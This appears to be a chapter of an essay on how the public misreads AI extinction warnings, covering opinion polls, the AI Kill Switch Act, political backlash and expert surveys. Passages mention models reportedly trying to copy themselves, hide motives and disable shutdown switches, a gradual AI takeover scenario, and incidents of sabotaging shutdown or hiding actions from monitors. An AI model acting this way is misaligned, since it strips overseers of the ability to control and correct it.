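Surveys that ask people about their media use and their opinions at the same time can't show which came first. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes, cites a 2024 American survey as showing that reading AI news can generate both trust and fear. But the results would look the same if people who already trusted or feared AI were more likely to read about it. Interviewing the same people repeatedly is better, because researchers can check whether those who watched more science fiction in the first round changed their opinions more by the second. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media use, interpersonal communication, and attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, used such a panel to test whether news, science fiction and conversation reinforce one another. Even then, people who choose science fiction may differ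 from those who don't in ways that also affect their later opinions.

Surveys taken before and after a single event can also mislead. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 per cent at a Harvard talk and discussion. But these people had chosen to attend, and no similar group heard a different talk. The press surge of September 2026 allows an unplanned before-and-after comparison across the whole country. The share who told Quinnipiac that AI will do more harm than good barely moved, which counts against a large effect of that month's news on general attitudes, though the question did not mention extinction.

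Random assignment solves the problem that people choose what they read. If chance decides who reads which story, the groups differ only by luck beforehand, and a large difference afterwards must come from the story. Bingaman, Brewer and Paintsil (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, ran such an experiment in a nationally representative online survey. Some participants read a text that presented AI as social progress, and others read one that presented it as Pandora's box, a danger that nobody can contain once it is out. Participants also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films, or no picture.

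In the study by Bingaman and colleagues, people who read the progress text were more supportive of AI than those who read about Pandora's box. The pictures, even the menacing ones, made no difference to opinions about developing, funding or banning it. This is the most direct evidence against blaming the Terminator photograph for misreadings. But they measured support for AI, not beliefs about how AI might cause harm. A picture could leave someone's support unchanged and still lead them to imagine the danger as a metal skeleton. Most participants had probably also seen these characters before, so one more picture would add little to any effect the films had already had.

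Pictures can matter in other subjects. In *A Clearer Picture*, Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues found that in news about war and conflict, images alone shifted opinions and intentions more than text alone. Readers may have learned to ignore a picture of a robot beside a story about a chatbot because, unlike a news photograph of war, it doesn't show anything that happened.

Other experiments on AI stories found small or inconsistent effects. In Obozintsev's experiment, students who read an article that combined progress with Pandora's box felt more positive emotions, but neither frame had any other detectable effect on their feelings, perceptions or opinions. Hoes and Gilardi, whose extinction headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of catastrophe, also looked for wider effects by measuring 19 outcomes across their three experiments, including belief in conspiracies and in falsehoods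 unrelated to AI. None of the 19 recorded what participants thought AI researchers claim, and a participant who rated AI as more dangerous after reading about extinction may have understood the warning correctly.

Wording can change how people picture AI. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) tested definitions of AI, and the two most effective ones made people less likely to focus on it as sentient or conscious. Other wording could plausibly have the opposite effect, though the institute was only trying to correct that idea.

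An experiment on the misreadings would not be difficult. Researchers could give people Hubinger's post, an accurate news story about it, or one of the garbled versions, and add a robot picture to half of the stories. They would then ask which of several statements Hubinger had made, and ask again a few weeks later to test memory. Suppose 500 people read the accurate story and 500 read a garbled one, and 30 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second say that he called extinction certain. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance alone typically moves it, is √(0.3 × 0.7/500 + 0.4 × 0.6/500), or 3 percentage points, so the 10-point gap would be more than three times as large. This comparison would use 1,000 people, and Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than ten times as many.

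## Do misreadings change which AI policies people support?

A misreading matters most if it changes which laws people want. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether misreadings do this, but pollsters have measured in detail which AI policies Americans want, and some of their questions indicate which policies would suit each misreading.

### Slow down, but don't stop

In September 2026, 86 per cent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent were opposed. The poll also offered four options for the pace of development. Slowing down was chosen by 47 per cent, and 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. A CBS News poll earlier that month also found that most people wanted slower development but not an end to it. Labow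 reports that in a survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, 8 per cent too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace.

Public First's poll for Politico found more support for a halt. According to The Express Tribune, 48 per cent said that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 per cent wanted them to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The gap between 48 and 30 per cent is probably due largely to the answer options. People who wanted to slow down had to choose between pausing and continuing, and "pause" sounds milder than "stop".

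*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on 30 October on a poll of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. The poll defined superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Of those polled, 58 per cent opposed companies building it and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. These totals don't show whether the belief about control explains the opposition, because the share who held both views could be anything from 19 to 58 per cent.

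### What a cost, a rival or a condition does to the answers

The clearest evidence on wording comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June. Respondents had to choose between pairs of policies, including a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
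| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or the ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| The ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The same ban won 63 per cent against no regulation and 21 per cent against standards. A campaigner could truthfully report either figure, but either alone would give a false impression. Together, the three results suggest that voters prefer standards to a ban, and a ban to no regulation. The institute found the same pattern for data centres. Fifty-seven per cent would have banned a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI rules, but only 38 per cent if the alternative was one whose AI systems had to follow safety rules.

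Mentioning a drawback seems to matter less. Ninety-one per cent told Quinnipiac that guardrails for AI were at least somewhat important when the question mentioned no drawback, and 86 per cent still supported standards that might slow development. But slower development is a vague drawback, and someone who pictures a delayed chatbot may answer differently from someone who pictures a delayed cancer drug.

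President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Mentioning China evidently didn't persuade many people, but respondents were choosing between the words "careful" and "rapid" as well as between two policies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a fairer comparison, in which people rated each aim separately. About 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said so of competing with China.

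An experiment across seven countries reached a similar result without relying on a single sentence. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment, showing 14,239 people pairs of invented regulatory proposals and asking which they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies set the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first, about four times the effect of either of the other features. The preference appeared in every country, but in China it was too weak to be statistically significant.

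### Which policy would suit each misreading?

The belief that safe AI is impossible weakens the case for a temporary pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building a superintelligence today carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe and that ten years of research would cut this to 10 per cent. A ten-year pause for that research would then lower the risk by 20 percentage points. If alignment is impossible in principle, research can't reduce the risk, and a pause only postpones it. Anyone who believes this should want a permanent ban, as Roman Yampolskiy does, or conclude that nothing can be done.

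Most survey questions about a pause don't show which respondents think alignment is impossible. These questions are about stopping "until" AI is proven safe, and a person who expects the proof next year can agree as readily as one who expects it never to come. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's findings on knowledge, 30 per cent of 2,000 adults said superhuman AI should never be developed, and roughly another 34 per cent said it should be developed only after somebody has confirmed that it can be controlled and made safe. But the 30 per cent may not think alignment is impossible. Sixty-five per cent of the whole sample thought the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it, and a perfectly aligned machine could still concentrate power.

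People can support a pause without being certain that AI will cause a disaster. One supporter, quoted by Common Dreams, argued that even a 5 per cent chance of a loose bioweapon or of a rogue AI hacker taking down the economy is too great.

People who imagine an evil robot suddenly revolting will want an off switch, because everyone would know when to press it. In the slower takeover that Ajeya Cotra describes, nobody would have an obvious reason to press it until it was too late. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 6 per cent disagreed. But most people who understand the alignment argument would agree too, so the figure doesn't show how many people imagine robots.

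Worry about misuse seems only weakly linked to support for rules aimed at users. About half of Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about misuse than about AI agents acting by themselves, yet only 8 per cent of voters chose the institute's "no regulation" option, which made users alone responsible for illegal activity. The samples were different, but the gap is large. Someone worried about misuse can also want rules for developers, such as a test of whether a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen. People who hear only about misuse may think such a test also protects them against misalignment.

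Suspecting that the warnings are a sales pitch could turn people against safety rules, particularly since Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have themselves called for a slowdown. Public First asked about the warnings and about whether development should continue, but its published totals don't show how the answers overlap. The 26 per cent who called the warnings marketing could all be among the 31 per cent who want development to continue, or none of them could.

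Quinnipiac's figures are more informative. Seventy-four per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 86 per cent supported independent standards, so at least 60 per cent must have held both views. Only 9 per cent opposed the standards, so opponents were at most about one in eight of those who distrusted the leaders. These figures show that suspicion of the companies usually goes with support for regulating them, although distrust is not quite the same as thinking that the warnings are marketing.

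### A worked case: the AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Its text is closer to what alignment researchers say than to the robot story its name suggests. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator", with no mention of hatred, consciousness or robots.

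The bill would require the largest developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. It would also have the government consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving its work to an older version. Developers would have 15 days to report an incident. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after deciding that an incident had occurred, and disobeying could cost a company $20 million a day.

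The definition is much wider than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Under the bill, any unintended goal counts, even one that somebody corrects in a minute. Separate definitions of an incident cover sabotaging a shutdown, hiding an ability or action from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or costs at least $100 million. The government could therefore act before anyone was hurt. It would also have wide discretion, because today's models often do things their developers didn't intend.

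The bill is otherwise narrow. It covers only systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and only companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The bill therefore appears not to cover a model that a company uses only internally, although Cotra's scenario takes place inside an AI company. The Secretary could change these definitions later.

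Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count either. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill addresses the problem of the Hugging Face attack, but that attack began in a test, so a company's lawyers could argue that the exemption applies. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that an agent loose on the internet is no longer in one.

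The larger difference from what many alignment researchers ask for is that the bill would not stop anyone from building anything. MIRI wants a worldwide halt until people can make superintelligence alignable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium becomes a self-interested country's best strategy once the harm from losing control is large enough compared with what the country could gain by racing. The bill instead assumes that companies will build very capable systems and be able to turn them off. Several safety groups knew its limits and endorsed it anyway. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, called it "a great step in the right direction" but said more work was needed on superintelligence.

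The bill also would not tell companies how to build a switch that still works when a system tries to disable it. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* says that models have been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch. A law can require a company to have a reliable switch, but building one for a much more capable system depends on research that alignment researchers consider unfinished.

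Some press coverage misdescribed the bill. Yona (2026), in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, opened with the *Terminator* films. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday* (2026) traced the effort to science fiction, and Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, presented it as a switch for AI that "turns into Skynet". Charles's headline also said that the government could shut AI down "on a whim". Under the bill, the Secretary would have to find that an incident had occurred, and the company could appeal to a federal court. But the order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered it, so critics have a reason to worry about the Secretary's discretion that doesn't depend on the Skynet scenario.

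The government has already forced AI models offline when no AI had rebelled. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users, so the order in practice shut the models down worldwide. Lieu's office attributes the order to the models' hacking abilities, which are largely a misuse concern. A kill switch is thus useful against several dangers, and people can support one for very different reasons. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that it remains unclear who should use such a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

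### Do people who understand more want different policies?

Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey tested respondents' knowledge of AI's present abilities and asked about their policy views. High scorers, who answered at least 12 of the 16 knowledge questions correctly, made up 24 per cent of the sample, and low scorers, who answered 7 or fewer correctly, made up 15 per cent. Seventy-two per cent of high scorers and 49 per cent of low scorers wanted superhuman AI never to be developed, or developed only after confirmation that it can be controlled. Seventy-nine per cent of high scorers and 48 per cent of low scorers considered potential extinction a good reason not to develop it.

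These gaps are too large to be sampling error, but they may not be due to knowledge. High scorers were older and better educated: 53 per cent had college degrees, compared with 22 per cent of low scorers. Lundgren and Tallberg found that older and better-educated people support regulation more. But people who know more about AI still supported it more after allowing for age, education and income, so demographics are probably not the whole explanation.

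The result also depends on how a survey measures knowledge. Among people who told Bryson Gillette that they had advanced or expert knowledge, 46 per cent supported unrestricted development, compared with 39 per cent of the low scorers, so confidence and a good score seem to go with opposite views. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who were interested in AI and looked for information about it knew more about the European Union's rules, but that this did not directly translate into support for regulation. Their support depended more on whether they thought the existing rules went far enough.

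None of these surveys asked respondents what researchers claim. Someone could get all 16 of Bryson Gillette's questions right and still believe that Hubinger considers extinction certain. The Harvard event described earlier came closer to changing people's understanding, because the audience heard the argument explained. Afterwards 96 per cent agreed that existential risk from AI should be a global priority, and estimates of the risk rose most among people who had known least about it. But *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* does not report attendees choosing between policies.

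So no one has tested whether misreadings change which policies people support. The experiment outlined earlier, with accurate and garbled news stories, could test this if participants also chose between specific policies, such as a permanent ban, a pause, standards and a kill switch. The Program for Public Consultation's (2025) questionnaire already briefs people separately on "bad actors" who might use AI and on the concern that AI itself could become dangerously capable. Giving each briefing to a different half of the sample would show whether the danger people have in mind changes the rules they choose.

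### Is broad support enough?

Many campaigners would say that misreadings don't matter much, because large majorities already want safety rules and voters don't need to understand alignment. The AI Policy Institute's results partly support this view. It asked about federal oversight in eight different ways, and support never fell below 59 per cent.

But general support for oversight doesn't establish which particular laws people favour. Lieu's office cited the institute's 86 per cent as support for "this exact kind" of shutdown capability, although the question specified no mechanism. The institute lists three quite different ones: control over the specialised chips, restrictions on the running model, and power over the data centre's electricity and network. The 86 per cent figure doesn't show which mechanism people would accept, or who they think should control it.

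The same survey gives a better example of why understanding could matter. Eighty-two per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, yet 66 per cent preferred mandatory standards to banning more powerful systems until research proves them safe, so at least 48 per cent gave both answers. Someone who thinks companies can demonstrate control by passing a test can consistently hold both views. But someone who accepts that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence would have to read the first statement as a ban, for now, on building one.

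Politicians could therefore satisfy most voters with a law that MIRI would consider useless, or with one that many of the same voters would consider extreme. Which law voters would still defend once they felt its drawbacks probably depends on what they think the problem is. It also depends on how much they care about AI, which few rank among their main concerns.

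## Have misreadings fed a political backlash?

Six days after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, President Trump called such concerns a "hoax". His remark is part of a backlash against the people who give these warnings, whom opponents treat as hysterics or schemers. A separate backlash targets AI itself and the companies that build it. Misreadings could contribute to either, because someone who hears "doom is certain" may scoff or panic. But so may someone who understood the warning correctly, and politicians and protesters usually have other reasons for what they do.

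### What officials answered in September 2026

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, responded within two days of Coxon's post. He put it down to "fear of data centers, fear of change" and other fears combined in "one well-written tweet", according to TNW's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). Constantin summarised Michael's view as a "doom loop". Coxon had claimed that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In the quoted remarks, Michael doesn't distort that claim, but he doesn't answer it either. He explains why so many people shared the post, and he could be right about that even if the danger is real.

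Michael's quarrel with Anthropic began before the post. In February he had accused its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of having a "God complex" (Lazarus, 2026, *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*). Amodei would not let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. He rejected a contract allowing "all lawful uses" because American law permits some domestic surveillance. The government then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and in August Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation as retaliation. When he dismissed Coxon's warning, Michael also told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. He would probably have been unsympathetic however carefully he had read the post.

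Trump went further on 14 September, when he said that efforts to limit AI were part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax* (2026). Calling the concerns a hoax accuses the people who raise them of lying and doesn't address their argument. The accusation fits badly with the academics who share the worry and have nothing to sell. Trump also said that he was the only "guardrail" AI needed, and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things (The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence are part of ‘sick* (2026)). In both remarks he conceded that there is something to guard against. Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, thought Trump's position set him against Congress as well as the industry's leaders.

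### Vance and Frankenstein

Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) quotes Vice-President JD Vance asking the hosts of the All-In Podcast why people at the frontier of AI were saying "Well, we've built Frankenstein" and proposing "a one-world governance structure" as the solution. His advice was "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." If it was too late for that, he said, they should build defences and give other companies the tools to protect themselves, and not ask the government for regulation.

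Parts of this respond to a distorted version of the warnings. Coxon and Hubinger were worried about a superintelligence that nobody has built, so "we've built Frankenstein" presents a forecast as something that has already happened. Amodei was also making a forecast that week when he said, according to the Greek broadcaster Skai, that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet within six to 12 months. He had asked Washington to coordinate checks on AI systems, if necessary together with China, which is an ambitious request but far short of a single world government.

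The Frankenstein comparison may also mislead. In Mary Shelley's novel, Frankenstein is the scientist, and the creature he abandons suffers, feels rejected and takes revenge. Listeners who know the story may therefore picture AI as a resentful being, but the alignment argument doesn't require AI to feel resentment. Vance probably meant only a dangerous invention.

The word "stop" is the strongest part of Vance's reply, and it involves no misreading. If Amodei believes his company may be building something catastrophic, he owes the public an account of why he continues. The left-wing magazine Current Affairs made the same demand in *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, and added that private companies shouldn't have such power over the future whether or not extinction is likely. But Amodei had said that everybody should slow down, a position endorsed by the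 heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's AI division, and Vance's reply left out this condition. A company that stops alone gives up its influence while its rivals carry on, so telling Amodei to stop doesn't answer his proposal that everybody slow down.

Vance's complaint about defensive tools was about hacking, which is mostly a misuse risk. He said companies were "desperate" for protection against the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models and couldn't get it. His own administration had contributed to that problem. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that in May the White House cited security in opposing Anthropic's plan to expand access to its Mythos model from roughly 50 companies to 120. The White House also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government as well, but Anthropic denied that it had too little.

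Vance's view of the companies' motives was less hostile than Trump's. "It's not about regulatory capture", he said of Amodei, adding that people who knew him considered him earnest. That contradicts David Sacks, one of the podcast's hosts, who had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). But in a clip that the journalist Aaron Rupar posted on 14 September (Rupar (2026)), Vance said it felt "a little bit weird" that so many AI companies were begging for regulation, and compared it to a Trojan horse. These views are consistent if he trusts Amodei but suspects the other companies.

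The misreadings in Vance's answer probably didn't produce his policy, because the policy came first. In February 2025 he told an international summit in Paris that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (GZERO's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025)). Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, offers party politics as another explanation and sees a half-sceptical act that other Republicans could copy as they look beyond Trump. But Vance had already spoken of "spiritual dark energy" around AI on 2 September, before Coxon's post, which suggests that some of his unease is genuine (Lotz (2026), in *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*).

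Vance's remarks were open to misreading. Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, reported that he said Americans "should not be scared". Three days later, CBN News (2026) published *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans*, with a headline in which Vance "Warns of 'Frankenstein'". Readers of the two headlines could easily think he had taken opposite sides.

### "Doomer" and "hysteria"

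A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, but the label covers people with very different beliefs. Hubinger's estimate of the risk, more than 10 per cent, is compatible with thinking that humanity will probably survive, whereas Yampolskiy puts the chance of extinction above 99 per cent. Calling both men doomers makes it easy to miss that Hubinger has not predicted catastrophe.

People also use "doomer" for things unrelated to extinction. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) applies it to Coxon's warning about the end of humanity, but Platformer applies it to a White House that wanted to limit access to a model for security reasons. Readers who have seen both uses will find it hard to say what a doomer believes.

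Commentary in the conservative outlet The Daily Wire is a clearer case of distortion. It describes Coxon as "sounding the alarm about how AI is going to destroy all of humanity", though Coxon had written "could". Its main argument is that he lacks credibility because he had spent only a few months at Anthropic, as "an entry-level employee". It also mentions his roughly three years at OpenAI, which weakens that argument considerably. Doubting an inexperienced witness is reasonable, but Hubinger endorsed the claim within hours, and his seniority removes that reason for doubt, even for someone who thinks he is wrong.

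### California's SB 1047

Opponents of AI rules had used false claims before. In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue the developers over catastrophes such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

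In June 2024 Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, told legislators that under a California AI bill, developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. This was false. The bill at that stage required developers to certify to a state agency, under penalty of perjury, that they had complied. In California, perjury means stating under oath something one knows to be untrue, so a developer who honestly failed to foresee misuse would not have committed it. The Brookings Institution, a research group in Washington, later listed the jail claim among misrepresentations of the bill.

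The false claim misstated the bill, not what alignment researchers believe. It probably didn't decide the outcome, because Wiener removed the perjury penalty in August and Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill at the end of September. Newsom argued that a law based on the cost of training would miss smaller, specialised models that could be just as dangerous, and would give the public a false sense of security. Others feared that liability would discourage companies from releasing models for anyone to modify. These are reasoned objections, though Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which also campaigned against the bill, had money at stake because both invest in AI companies.

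The industry has since put far more money into elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. The group argues that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies, cost jobs and help China, and that Congress should pass one national framework. These arguments don't depend on misreading the warnings, because someone could accept a 10 per cent risk of extinction and still think that 50 different state laws are a poor way to reduce it. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI rules.

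### Did conservatives turn against the warnings?

YouGov's polling by ideology over time is the best available test of whether the backlash has reached voters. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. In September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent (YouGov). Concern was therefore 17 points higher among liberals than conservatives in 2026, almost entirely because it had risen among liberals.

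If conservatives had turned against the warnings, their concern should have fallen, but it fell by only one point. Hostile leaders may still have had an effect, because conservative concern might otherwise have risen as liberal concern did. Two measurements three years apart aren't enough to tell whether it would have.

Several other results suggest that the partisan divide is recent or depends on the question. Travis M.'s analysis of October 2025 data, for Clearer Thinking, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. His model, which included demographic characteristics, explained only 8 per cent of the variation between people. In another YouGov survey, published before September 2026, which asked whether any technology might end the human race, 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned. In a poll taken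 on 18–21 September, after Trump's "hoax" remark, 53 per cent of Democrats but 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)). That gap is much wider, but the question covered every risk of AI, including job losses, and the figures include only people who gave the strongest answer.

Party loyalty could explain the trend without any misreading. Trump's administration, which Democrats distrust, now promotes AI, so liberals may worry more about the technology. Liberals may also have grown more suspicious of AI companies. When YouGov asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI might wipe out humanity, 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov (2023)). The wording of that question doesn't help to decide between these explanations, because people can answer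 it without knowing what researchers have said.

### Anger at AI and the companies that build it

Some people in the industry blame the warnings for the public's hostility to AI. According to Fortune (2026), the investor Gavin Baker accused Amodei in August 2026 of fuelling negative views of AI, which have contributed to opposition to data centres, and called on him to present it more positively. Baker had also attributed a claim to Amodei that Anthropic's communications chief called "Complete and utter nonsense".

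Many people object to data centres for local reasons, such as electricity prices, water and noise. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, support for banning a local data centre fell by about a third when safety rules were promised, which is a rough measure of how much of the opposition concerns AI itself. The people who wanted such rules may have been thinking of fraud or privacy rather than extinction.

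Axios described an "online panic" in September, when millions of people learned that leading researchers routinely calculate the risk of human extinction. Some may have thought researchers were certain of extinction, but the actual estimates are alarming enough. Legislators grew fearful too, and Hajdari (2026) reported a new push in Congress to ban superintelligent AI outright.

Protesters had acted on the warnings well before then. Members of the group Stop AI have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and in September 2025 two men went on hunger strike, one outside Anthropic's offices there and the other outside Google DeepMind's in London. The London protester asked DeepMind to stop releasing more powerful models if the other leading companies agreed to do the same. That demand closely follows the logic of the warnings, including the point that it is hard for one company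 to stop alone. Even if a hunger strike is excessive, it isn't evidence that he misunderstood the warnings.

Prosecutors have also linked fear of AI to violence. In April 2026 they charged a man from Texas with throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. According to the federal charges, he had a document about the danger AI poses to humanity. These allegations don't establish which warnings he had read, whether he understood them, or what else was going on in his life. Someone who believes that extinction is certain may feel that he has nothing to lose, but even a belief in a 10 per cent chance could lead someone to persuade himself that violence is justified.

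Critics have sometimes accused people who warn about AI of encouraging violence, and a misreading has clearly done some damage here. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that governments enforcing an international ban should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Some readers took this as a call for attacks on AI companies. He was describing a last resort for states enforcing a treaty, and he has said that he opposes violence by individuals. An airstrike is still violent, and a reader can understand his proposal perfectly and find it appalling.

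## Would better explanations correct the misreadings?

Researchers who feel misunderstood usually try to explain themselves more clearly. That may help someone who wrongly thinks they predicted certain doom. It is less likely to persuade a politician who wants faster development or a voter who worries more about rent, because both may already understand the warning.

The deficit model is the assumption that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks knowledge, and that supplying facts will end the disagreement. Applied to AI, it predicts that people who dismiss the warnings have never encountered the argument for instrumental convergence, and would accept the warnings if someone explained it to them. Social scientists mostly use the term as a criticism.

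### How much does knowledge change attitudes?

Nick Allum and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts were slightly more favourable to science in general, but the link varied a lot between fields of science.

Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) tested 1,540 American adults on scientific facts and numerical reasoning, and asked how worried they were about climate change. The best scorers were slightly less worried on average, though they should have been the most worried if ignorance explained the doubts. They were also more divided, because high scorers on each side of the cultural argument held their side's view more firmly. Kahan thinks people use what they know to defend their own group's position. The same could happen with AI, now that liberals worry more than conservatives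 about it ending humanity.

AI may be a partial exception so far. In the Bryson Gillette survey described earlier, people who scored well on questions about AI's abilities were much more likely to want limits on superhuman AI. But the survey only measured what people already knew, so it can't show that teaching people about AI would increase support for limits.

An explanation can correct a misreading without changing the listener's opinion. Testing one therefore means checking both whether people can restate the claim and whether they accept it. Studies of AI warnings have nearly always measured acceptance.

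### Experts who don't know the argument

Experts have gaps in their knowledge too. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed about 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and 111 replied. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The abstract wrongly says that 21 per cent had *heard* of it, which makes respondents seem much less familiar with the term than they were.

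People can know an idea without knowing its name. Fifty-one per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, so at least 14 per cent must have accepted roughly that conclusion without being familiar with the term.

The experts' answers fell into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected self-preservation drives and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool doesn't expect it to resist anything, so they will probably find the claim that it may resist shutdown absurd, however clearly the speaker explains it.

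Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. This is the deficit model applied to experts, and his evidence for it is modest. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that view. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who fear AI have more reason to learn the terms. The sample included about ten safety researchers who were both familiar with the terms and worried, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

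Field also tried supplying the missing arguments. He randomly gave each participant one of four texts: a summary of alignment fears by Stuart Russell, an older essay about dangerous technologies, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction. Participants liked Russell's text best, but their opinions barely changed whichever text they read. This is weak evidence against the deficit model, because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could have missed any effect that wasn't large.

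When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, the experts contradicted one another. One named the belief that AI "can be turned off" if it behaves badly, and another the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans. A third said that people wrongly assume the warnings are only about language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Only the third answer concerns what the warnings say, since the first two are positions in the argument itself.

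### An evening at Harvard

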